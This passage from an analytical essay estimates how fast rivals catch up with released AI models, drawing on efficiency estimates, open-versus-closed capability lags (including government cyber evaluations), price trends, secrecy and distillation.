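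The calculation also needs the lowest loss that any model could reach, which KIberblick lists among the unknowns that Pachocki acknowledges. Let E be this floor, F the training compute and m the efficiency of the methods. If the loss follows the usual formula, E + A · (m · F)^(−α), then a fall from L₁ to L₂ requires effective compute, m · F, to grow by a factor of

((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/α).

The table applies this to the fall from 0.91 to 0.76. Its α of 0.155 comes from the formula in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, which other researchers fitted to different text, so the table is only an illustration.

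| Assumed floor E | Gain from methods if training compute stayed the same | Gain from methods if training compute grew tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2-fold | 0.3-fold |
| 0.5 | 19-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 0.6 | 71-fold | 7.1-fold |

The same two measurements could result from a 71-fold gain in efficiency or from methods that got worse. METR's finding that the loss fell seven times as fast therefore does not mean that replacement compute did too.

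Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect later training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from trial-and-error training. A rival that wanted to replace o3 would need those later methods too, and pretraining loss doesn't show what they cost.

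### What a private gain does to older releases

If a leading developer finds a method that cuts training compute threefold and keeps the method secret, it can use 10^26 FLOP to train a model that would previously have taken 3 × 10^26. Open-weight models from before the discovery therefore lose their lead sooner.

Pachocki expects further important abilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, according to KIberblick. OpenAI would reach that range from 0.76 in about five or six months at the rate METR measured after February 2026, compared with around three years at the earlier rate. If the faster rate continues, a model published today could lose its lead much sooner than its publisher expects.

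Older weights still save as much compute as before for a rival that doesn't know the secret method. If a released model took 10^26 FLOP to train with methods the rival knows, the rival still needs 10^26 FLOP to train an equally capable one, no matter how little compute the leader would now need. Replacement compute therefore differs between developers, and the leader's own figure is a poor guide to how much a release helps others.

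The difference can be large. If publicly known methods double in efficiency each year, a rival with a tenth of the compute and no new chips would need 40 months to match the release without the secret method. If it learns the method at any point in the first 21 months, perhaps from a published paper or a newly hired engineer, it can match the release after 21 months.

If the developer trains a model with the secret method and then publishes it, the model is worth more to the rival than the compute used to train it. If training took 10^26 FLOP, the rival would need 3 × 10^26 FLOP to match the model without the method. At the same twofold rate, this adds 19 months to the 40 months the rival would otherwise gain from the release.

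## Observed catch-up: matched models and measured time lags

Leading developers keep most of their efficiency figures private, but outsiders can compare finished models. If a later model matches an earlier one with r times less compute and comes out m months after it, the yearly factor is

g = r^(12/m).

A tenfold saving works out to a factor of 10 per year if the two models came out a year apart, 100 if six months apart and a million if two months apart. When the gap is short, chance differences in release dates can therefore change the annual rate enormously.

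### Later models that matched earlier ones

The matched pair furthest apart in time is OpenAI's GPT-3, presented in May 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that reasons before answering, released in August 2025. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the six-FLOP rule gives 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training gpt-oss-20b took about the same compute. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b uses 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion weights for each token, so that compute would cover about 15 trillion tokens, nearly fifty times as many as GPT-3 trained on.

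For that compute, OpenAI got a much better score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that came before MMLU-Pro. Epoch AI estimated how much compute the old methods would have needed to reach that score, based on how MMLU scores had risen with compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning models. It found an improvement of 2 to 5 times a year. Over five years that compounds to between 37 and 4,300 times as much compute, so even this long comparison leaves a lot of doubt. The estimate also depends on a single exam, and some of the improvement comes from reasoning.

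Meta released the largest Llama 3.1 model on July 23, 2024, and DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 on December 26. DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched the Llama model on MMLU and did much better in mathematics and programming. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) compares the chip time used to train them. DeepSeek's final run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which are H100s that NVIDIA slowed down to comply with American export rules. Meta's took about 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, 11 times as many. The ratio in operations is nearly the same, since Epoch AI lists 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 for its model. DeepSeek therefore used less chip time because its training needed fewer operations, not because it ran more operations per chip-hour.

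An 11.5-fold reduction in training compute over five months implies a factor of about 300 a year, but developers could have achieved some of that reduction before Llama 3.1 came out. Llama 3.1 uses every weight for every token, while DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion. Mistral had released a large mixture-of-experts model in April 2024, but Meta chose the older dense design because it was easier to train reliably. An efficient developer could probably have matched Llama 3.1 with much less compute on the day of its release. Josephson also thinks the changes that helped DeepSeek most are scale-dependent.

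For the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1, the implied yearly fall in required training compute depends almost entirely on the starting date. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and guesses 4 × 10^25 for o1, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used comparatively little compute for the later training. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the finished model on December 5, and DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. The tenfold difference in compute implies a fall by a factor of about 650 a year if you count from the preview, and almost 90 million if you count from the finished model. R1 roughly matched the finished o1 in mathematics, scoring 97.3% on MATH, but its 71.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was a few points lower than o1's score.

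DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which accounts for about 3.3 × 10^24 of R1's 4 × 10^24 FLOP. It then added reasoning training, which took comparatively little compute once OpenAI had shown that the idea worked. DeepSeek therefore did not discover a tenfold saving in those few weeks. The comparison is good evidence that a rival with an efficient base model can add a new ability quickly, but it is not useful for estimating g.

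Two models from Alibaba make a fairer comparison because the same company trained both. Qwen2.5-72B came out in September 2024. Qwen3-30B-A3B followed about seven and a half months later and took roughly a tenth of the compute to train. With pretraining alone, the two models' test results were very close, which implies that the compute needed to reach the same results fell by a factor of 40 a year. After post-training, the newer model, which reasons before it answers, was clearly ahead. But it costs about as much per token as the older one and generates many more tokens, so it is more expensive to use. Alibaba could also train the newer model on the outputs of a larger Qwen 3 model.

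On Epoch AI's capability index, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scores 142.0. The version of R1 that DeepSeek released three months later scores 142.2 with about an eighth of the estimated compute.

| Earlier model | Later model | Months apart | Compute saving | Implied yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | gpt-oss-20b | 62 | none, but a much better score | 2 to 5 |
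| Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | 5.1 | 11.5-fold | 300 |
| o1 (preview) | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 | tenfold | 650 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.5 | tenfold | 40 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 3.1 | eightfold | 4,000 |

The larger factors are not credible as rates of progress because well-known pairs of models exaggerate the usual rate. People notice a pair when the newer model soon matches the older one with much less compute, and nobody keeps a list of the later models that took as much compute as their predecessors. The Qwen factor of 40 is the most believable of the high ones, but it has the same selection bias.

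Following one developer over time avoids some of this problem. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V3 scores 133 with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, and DeepSeek-V3.2, released less than a year later, scores 146 with 4.2 × 10^24. That 13-point gain is larger than the eight points between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Training compute grew by only about a quarter, so it cannot explain much of the improvement. Reasoning probably explains a good deal of it, since only V3.2 is a reasoning model. The rest could have come from better methods, better data or the outputs of other companies' models, but the scores don't measure how much each contributed.

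### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The time lag is the number of months between a closed model reaching some level of ability and the release of an equally good model that anyone can download. Measuring it requires only release dates and test results, not an estimate of training compute.

For every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It resampled the benchmark scores many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted the open-weight model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. The lag between the two dates averaged four months, compared with three in Epoch AI's previous calculation, which covered January 2023 to October 2025.

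The 5% standard is generous to open-weight models, since a model can pass it while probably being worse. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, illustrates the difference. It scored 151.6 on the index, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was then five months old. But the roughly 90% uncertainty interval for Kimi's score runs from 148 to 159, so it could equal several newer closed models.

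The gap in ability suggests an even longer lag. Open-weight models were eight index points behind on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Epoch AI gives two reasons its figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones, and leading companies do not release all of their best models.

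The lag matters directly for cyber attacks, because defenders can use the months before an open-weight model catches up to fix their software. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute, puts this lag at four to seven months. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025.

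AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, ranging from work for a technically minded beginner to work for an expert with ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before it. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it.

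DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the network it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model for cyber attacks even when new. The range of four to seven months therefore fits the best open-weight model but is too short for the runner-up. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few such networks. It also thinks its setup slightly underestimates what open-weight models can do.

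Other evaluations of GLM-5.2 show how much the lag depends on the test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found GLM-5.2's cyber skills comparable to those of Opus 4.6, but its overall ability comparable to that of the older GPT-5.2. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 on the Intelligence Index.

| Test of GLM-5.2 (released June 16, 2026) | Closed model with similar results | Lag in months |
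|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 |
| Short cyber tasks, AISI | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 |
| Cyber skills, CAISI | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 |
| Overall ability, CAISI | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 |
| Simulated network, AISI | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 |

The lag for the same model doubles from the top of the table to the bottom. It is longest where the model has to plan and carry out a long series of actions, though CAISI's overall figure shows that this is not the only cause of a long lag. CAISI (2026) had also found a long lag in a May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it put about eight months behind the frontier.

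The narrowing that AISI found may not have lasted. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2026 result in which the best open-weight model for cyber attacks, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the two results can't show a trend. But AISI had warned that its measurement did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. After such a jump, the lag grows by a month every month until an open-weight model matches it. Outside cyber security, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

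For people who will never train a model or rent a cluster, the relevant lag is the time until a model with frontier-level performance can run on hardware they own. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

### Kimi K3

Before Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, American companies and officials had been reassured by estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 then beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding, which means building the visible part of websites and apps. Moonshot wrote in its launch post, *Kimi K3*, that the model still trailed those two overall.

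K3 was weeks behind on general tests. It scored 57 on the Intelligence Index, against 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder describes this score as on par with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and with GPT-5.5, which were seven and 12 weeks older than K3. On GDPval v2, a test of office work, K3 had an Elo rating of 1,668 and Fable 5 had 1,760. Under the usual Elo formula, this 92-point gap means that K3 would win about 37% of direct comparisons with Fable 5.

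The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American institutes, found that K3 did much worse on cyber attacks. One test used 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which is running any code the attacker likes on the victim's machine, while the best models managed it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

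K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while GLM-5.2 on average had not come close. The two most capable closed models completed it six and seven times in ten. Whether K3 has caught up therefore depends on whether an attacker needs an attack to work every time or can keep trying. The network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a failed attempt costs the attacker only money.

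The joint assessment gives no lag in months. The best independent clue comes from Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. On its test of long attack scenarios, every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025, closed models solved their first scenarios in early 2026, and K3 has now solved its first too. That suggests a lag of roughly four to six months. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi similarly judges that K3 is at least four months behind and most likely six. thezvi also thinks K3 is closer to the frontier in post-training than in pretraining, and that it does better on benchmarks than in practical use.

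The same lag in months also represents a larger gap in capability than it used to, because the length of the tasks that models can complete is growing faster. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by scaling01 gives a doubling time of about four months. At that rate, a model six months behind the leader can handle tasks about a third as long. At the earlier doubling time of seven months, it could handle tasks more than half as long.

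### What falling prices measure

Users notice catch-up mainly as a fall in price. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the lowest available price per token for each model from April 2024 to October 2025, using archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used on a test, because a newer model may charge less per token but write far more of them. Then they fitted the formula

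ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ · ln(s / (1 − s)) + β₂ · t,

where s is the share of questions the model gets right and t is time in years. With the score held fixed, the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year.

Among models that offered the best combination of price and score, prices fell by a factor of between 5 and 10 a year. The evidence is good for science questions, with 93 models, but thin for programming, with 19, where Gundlach and colleagues cannot rule out that prices did not fall at all. Prices fell much faster for high scores than for low ones, by a factor of 31 a year in the top group of science results and 1.7 in the bottom group.

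Cheaper chips and thinner profit margins lower prices too, so the factor of 5 to 10 overstates the improvement in methods. To remove the effect of margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Any company can host these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. After dividing by the fall in chip prices, they got a factor of about 3 a year.

This factor describes the operations needed to answer a question. A developer can reduce them without reducing training compute by training a smaller model on more text. Epoch AI finds that the amount of training text per active weight in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. If training compute stays the same, the six-FLOP rule implies that a model with 3.1 times as much text per weight has 1.76 times fewer weights, and so needs 1.76 times fewer operations to produce each token.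 Users save money, but a rival would still need the same compute to train such a model. The price study is therefore only indirect evidence about g, though it fits the lower estimates better than a factor of 60.

### When an old model costs too much to run

The fall in price comes from new models that match old ones, because the old ones get cheaper to run only through better chips. The largest Llama 3 model still performs two operations per weight for each token it writes, or about 8 × 10^11. A newer model that did the same work with 3 billion active weights would need 6 × 10^9 per token, about 135 times fewer, and would still need far fewer in total even if it wrote ten times as many tokens.

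Hosting an old model also has a fixed cost. At the roughly $3 per chip-hour that Karpathy's GPT-2 run cost, the 16 H100s that hold the largest Llama 3 cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 a month, however few people use the model. A hosting company can spread that over many customers while the model is popular. Once most of them have moved to something cheaper, it has to charge the rest more or stop offering the model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the lowest price of some old models went up, usually because cheap hosts had dropped them. They left out these increases because the technology had not got worse.

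Anyone willing to pay for the chips can still run the old weights, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the job. A company that answers millions of routine questions will switch to the cheaper model, but an attacker who needs one good result may not care about the price difference. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Such an attack could be worth buying even at ten times that cost. The cheaper model may also be a closed one that refuses to help, in which case it does not replace the old weights for this purpose.

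Models that catch up are not always cheap. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 cost $0.94 per task on its index, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's $1.04 and about three times GLM-5.2's $0.32.

### Why a lag in months is not a rate of depreciation

A four-month lag is the time between two developers reaching the same ability. The second developer can get there in several ways, which affect the value of the first developer's weights differently, so the lag alone doesn't show that a model's embodied compute is worth nothing after four months.

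The same time lag can reflect different changes in replacement compute. Suppose a leader trains a model with 10^26 FLOP and a rival matches it four months later. If the rival used better methods and needed only 10^25 FLOP, replacement compute has fallen tenfold for everyone who knows those methods. If the rival used the same methods and obtained ten times as many chips, replacement compute has not fallen, and the leader's weights would still save a third developer the full 10^26 FLOP. If the rival trained on answers from the leader's model, only developers who can get such answers can make the same saving.

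The formula for months gained shows how a larger budget affects the lag. Suppose the rival's runs are a tenth the size of the leader's and both grow fivefold a year. With equal methods, the rival's lag is 10.2 months if g is 3 and 7.1 months if g is 10. If export controls then stopped the rival from adding chips, its wait at g = 10 would rise to 12 months, even though methods were improving as fast as before. A measured lag of four months fits g = 10 if the leader has 3.7 times as much compute, and g = 3 if it has 2.5 times as much, so working out g from the lag requires knowing the leader's compute advantage. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the overall gap in compute between American and Chinese developers has not changed much, which would explain why the lag has been fairly stable, whatever the value of g.

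K3 seems to have combined all three ways of catching up. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, Moonshot claims that K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2, released a year earlier. If efficiency rose 2.5-fold every year, a rival with a tenth of the compute and no new chips would need 30 months to match a released model, five times the lag that thezvi estimates for K3. K3 also has 2.8 trillion weights, compared with one trillion in K2, and thezvi thinks it is "somewhat distilled". Moonshot has not said how much compute it used, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. GLM-5.3 is a simpler case. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, so Z.ai improved the model without paying for a new pretraining run.

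The lag, however, is a more direct measure than g of the months gained by a release. By CAISI's comparison, if OpenAI had published the weights of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the public would have had a model of that overall ability about six months before GLM-5.2. This lag includes the effect of everything Z.ai did to catch up, whether by improving its methods, buying compute or learning from other models. It would be longer for a developer with less compute than Z.ai, and for Z.ai itself if other companies had released nothing for it to learn from.

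## Whether rivals with less compute can use the efficiency gains

The depreciation reply relies on the unstated premise that a rival with limited compute can train as efficiently as the estimates of g describe. If replacement compute falls tenfold in a year because one company found better methods, a rival with a tenth of the compute can match the released model at the end of that year only if its methods are equally good.

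In Epoch AI's newsletter in April 2026, Anson Ho considered whether a developer with little compute could gain efficiency by inventing better methods faster than the leaders do, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Ho asked whether any of these helps the smaller developer much more than it helps the leaders. If both sides gain equally, a tenfold compute gap stays tenfold.

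The depreciation reply has to pass an easier test than that, because it depends only on rivals getting the efficiency gains soon. A method that helps everyone equally won't let a rival catch up with the leaders, but it does reduce the compute needed to match a model they have already released. At g = 10, a rival with equally good methods, a tenth of the compute and no new chips matches the released model after 12 months.

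### Inventing better methods

Of the three routes, only invention could take a rival past the leaders. Ho sees some reasons for optimism. A developer short of compute has to look for savings, and it can take more risks with unusual methods because it loses less when a training run fails. DeepSeek, for example, invented a memory-saving version of attention and a popular procedure for trial-and-error training.

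But testing new methods also takes compute, especially to check whether they still work in larger runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compare OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that published their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million, each over a slightly later 12-month period. OpenAI spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax and 23 times as much as Z.ai.

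Ho also points out that the leaders can pay more for talent. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. The transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Ho concedes that those inventions may not have required much compute, and three examples aren't enough to separate the effect of compute from that of hiring the best people. Still, he thinks developers with little compute are more likely to lag the leaders in innovation than to outpace them. Scale-dependent gains, which are larger in larger runs, also favour the leaders.

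### Copying the leaders' methods

In principle, copying alone could make up for a tenfold gap in research compute. Denain and Wu estimate that only 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, machine-written training data, unreleased models and other research. A rival with a tenth of OpenAI's research compute budget could therefore afford final runs as large as OpenAI's if it knew exactly what to do and needed no experiments.

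Neither Chinese company comes close to that. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's research compute spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's. OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax on research compute, but 15 times as much on final runs. The gap with Z.ai narrows less, from 23 times to 18 times. MiniMax's higher share depends on a rough estimate for its video generator, Hailuo. Without Hailuo's training runs, the share is about 12%, although this is probably too low because the total still includes Hailuo's experiments.

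The effort to recreate AlphaFold 2 shows how much outsiders can do with little information. AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. DeepMind presented it at a conference in late 2020 without publishing the full method. In *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) list five general ideas they had learned from the conference, such as using attention to relate distant parts of the protein and adjusting the positions of atoms directly. They tried many combinations of these ideas, added one of their own, and published a system called RoseTTAFold about seven months after AlphaFold 2 appeared.

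RoseTTAFold clearly beat every entry from the conference's prediction contest except AlphaFold 2. Ho reads the published chart as showing that RoseTTAFold's predictions scored about 80% on average for how closely they matched the real protein shapes, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. He estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP to train and AlphaFold 2 about twice that. Baek and colleagues say limited hardware may be one reason for the lower score. Their chips had too little memory for large proteins, so they trained on fragments.

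RoseTTAFold is good evidence that capable researchers can get near a new result within months from an outline of the method, but weak evidence that copying makes up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Its training compute differed from that of DeepMind's system only about twofold, and it still performed worse. DeepMind published its full method on the same day as the RoseTTAFold paper, so nobody knows how much longer the outsiders would have needed to match DeepMind's system on their own.

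Reasoning models spread even faster. Several developers released their own within months of OpenAI's o1, and Ho has heard that Anthropic needed only about two weeks to reproduce the idea. But he doubts that copying favours small developers enough to offset a tenfold gap. The leaders can copy too, especially from rivals that publish their models, and researchers move between companies in both directions. Ho also cites an economic study in which a firm's market value rose by 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar technology spent 10% more on research. He grants that market value is not comparable to compute, but such a small effect does not suggest that copying can replace a large budget.

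### What secrecy does to the rate

Developers can try to prevent copying by keeping their methods secret. If a rival learns every method after the same delay, it stays behind, but its g does not change. Secrecy lowers the rival's g only if the delays keep getting longer or the rival never learns some methods.

For example, suppose the leaders' methods improve tenfold a year, but half of that progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, stays inside their companies. The rival's methods then improve by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, a year. With a tenth of the compute and no new chips, the rival needs 24 months to match a released model, instead of the 12 it would need if it had access to all of the progress.

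An equal split between shared and private progress is plausible. Mertens and colleagues found that the two contributed about equally to the 50-fold fall in the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest exam score. They conclude that methods may spread more slowly than people often assume. But they give each company a fixed level of efficiency, so the private half may be a standing advantage of certain companies rather than one that grows every year. The private half also includes the benefit of having a stronger model to learn from.

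*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, examines how developers could protect their methods. A secret method may give its owner an advantage for weeks or for years, depending on how soon others discover it or something better replaces it. Short ideas are the hardest to protect. Someone could pass on the central idea of the transformer in a casual conversation, but a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is much harder to steal. Some ideas are visible from outside. Anyone who used o1 could tell that it reasoned before answering, even though OpenAI kept the details private.

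Twenty experts who advised RAND judged several kinds of attack to be feasible even for an amateur with $1,000 and a few days, including using exposed passwords and getting information from former employees. Stopping the most capable governments would take isolated buildings, a ban on working remotely with secret methods, and strict separation between teams. In RAND's example of the highest level of protection, a researcher does not know who works on the neighbouring project. Such measures would slow the developer's own research, so companies will probably accept some leaks. Secrecy is therefore more likely to delay rivals' access to most methods than to prevent it permanently, and the delays will probably be longest for complicated engineering.

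RAND also compares stolen methods with stolen weights. Weights are useful immediately. A method can improve every later model, but only for someone with the compute, data and engineers to train one, so a leaked method could help Z.ai a great deal and a group with sixteen H100s very little. Weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them, so an open release may let rivals learn those methods sooner.

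### Training on the leaders' outputs

Ho finds distillation the most promising of the three routes. DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on material from its reasoning model R1. Reaching the same scores without distillation would have required several times as much pretraining compute on the science test GPQA and at least a hundred times as much on the mathematics test MATH. Because the two results differed so much, Ho was wary of relying on either and looked for savings across a broader range of abilities.

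There is little broader evidence. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best other open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, and so with about a sixth of the pretraining compute. But its developers had also improved things other than distillation, so Ho treats sixfold as the upper limit for distillation in that case. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. Ho concludes from these cases that distillation can probably reduce compute several-fold.

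The data for distillation are not hard to get. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distil R1. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and it says MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges, according to Denain and Wu. At Ho's figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange, that is about 130 billion tokens, over thirty times what DeepSeek used. The practice also seems to be spreading. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated ways of training on the outputs of American models.

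Distillation works less well as the student gets smaller, and some abilities suffer much more than others:

| Model | Weights used per token | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of its teacher's score on MATH. But on AIME, another set of competition problems, it scored 28.9%, compared with the teacher's 79.8%, and on the science questions it did only a little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Ho would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities. So if a rival wants only one narrow ability, and a small model can learn it, the rival may be able to replace a released model with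 very little compute. Replacing everything the model can do will take much more.

Leading developers can also keep their best models to themselves or sell access only to selected customers. A rival cannot get all of a reasoning model's skill by copying its answers, so it still has to build practice environments and run its own trial-and-error training.

Ho thinks the three routes together probably do not make up for a tenfold compute gap. He thinks invention and copying give small developers little or no relative advantage, and he guesses that distillation narrows the gap severalfold without closing it. If distillation cuts the compute needed fourfold, for example, a tenfold gap becomes 2.5-fold. He holds this view tentatively, describing some of the evidence as "shoddy" and asking readers for better data. He does not rule out that small developers could catch up, especially after another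 breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

### Earlier releases as a cause of fast catch-up

Distillation makes the depreciation reply partly circular. According to the reply, a release gives rivals little because they catch up quickly anyway. But the rivals in the catalogues caught up quickly partly because they could download some strong models and pay to use others. If developers had released less, rivals would have caught up more slowly, and each new release would be worth more to them.

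Open weights help rivals in ways that a paid service does not. A rival with the weights can generate as many answers as its own chips allow, and the developer cannot cut off its access. The rival can also see the probability that the model gives to every possible next token, whereas a service may show only the finished text. Distillation originally meant training on these probabilities, which contain more information than the text alone.

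A rival can also start from the weights and train them further. Models made this way are very common in the data researchers use. In the collection analysed by Mertens and colleagues, 770 models are built on only 211 base models, so at least 559 of them are modified versions of a base model. Some were made by the company that trained the base model, but anyone else needed the weights to make one.

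Rivals have learned from closed models too. Ho mentions an analysis of unusual word choices which suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on outputs from OpenAI's models to outputs from Google's Gemini, though he does not know how much weight to give it. He has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's. If rivals learn mostly from closed models, ending open releases would slow them less than the circularity argument implies.

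Nobody has measured how much of the catch-up came from access to other models, but probably not all of it did. Epoch AI notes that some studies find very fast progress even after attempts to exclude distilled models and machine-written training data. Those attempts could exclude only known cases.

### Whether to count distilled models

Researchers disagree about whether to include distilled models when estimating g. Ho and colleagues excluded them from their main 2025 estimate because they wanted to know how ability depends on the compute used in a model's own final training run. A distilled model also benefits from its teacher's compute, which that figure leaves out.

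Scher, whose estimates of the speed of catch-up are among the highest, considers the exclusion unprincipled because developers will normally use existing models to train new ones. They can generate data with the models, distill them or have them help with research. Scher admits that access to these models is not guaranteed, citing a report that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude.

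Including distilled models barely changed Ho and colleagues' estimate, but this does not make the dispute unimportant, because the result is weak evidence about catch-up. Their estimate follows the most capable models at each date, while many distilled models are smaller, weaker versions of those. They also could not reliably tell which models were distilled. OpenAI's o3, for instance, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5, and many recent models trained on unknown amounts of machine-written text. Their estimates with and without distilled models therefore probably both include some distillation.

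Scher's approach suits forecasts of what rivals will be able to do, but the value of a release depends on what rivals could have done without it. Excluding models that their developers describe as distilled helps to measure this, but the remaining models still got a lot of help from released models in other ways.

### What a rate without releases would exclude

Which kinds of help to exclude when estimating rivals' progress depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to publish one model should ask how fast rivals would progress without that model and anything derived from it, but with every other model still available. A government considering an end to all open releases should exclude the help that rivals get from any open weights, but not what they can learn from closed models. A researcher would have to exclude both kinds of help to find out what a rival could do entirely alone.

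That last rate would exclude models trained on another developer's outputs or built from another developer's weights, and savings from methods that rivals learned by studying released models. It could include a model that a company distilled from its own larger model, but only if the larger model's compute were added, since a rival working alone would have to train that larger model first. Public catalogues do not contain enough information to calculate this rate, because developers seldom disclose where their training data came from.

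An example shows how much the exclusions could matter. Suppose the compute needed for some ability falls 100-fold in two years, so the measured g is 10. Nobody distils at the start and every developer does by the end, which cuts the compute needed fourfold. All other improvements then account for a 25-fold fall, or fivefold a year. The table gives the wait for a rival with a tenth of the compute and no new chips, for this saving and two others.

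| Saving from distillation | Yearly factor without it | Months to match the release with no model to learn from | Months if the rival can distil an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 7.1 | 14 | 10 |
| Fourfold | 5 | 17 | 7 |
| Sixfold | 4.1 | 20 | 4 |

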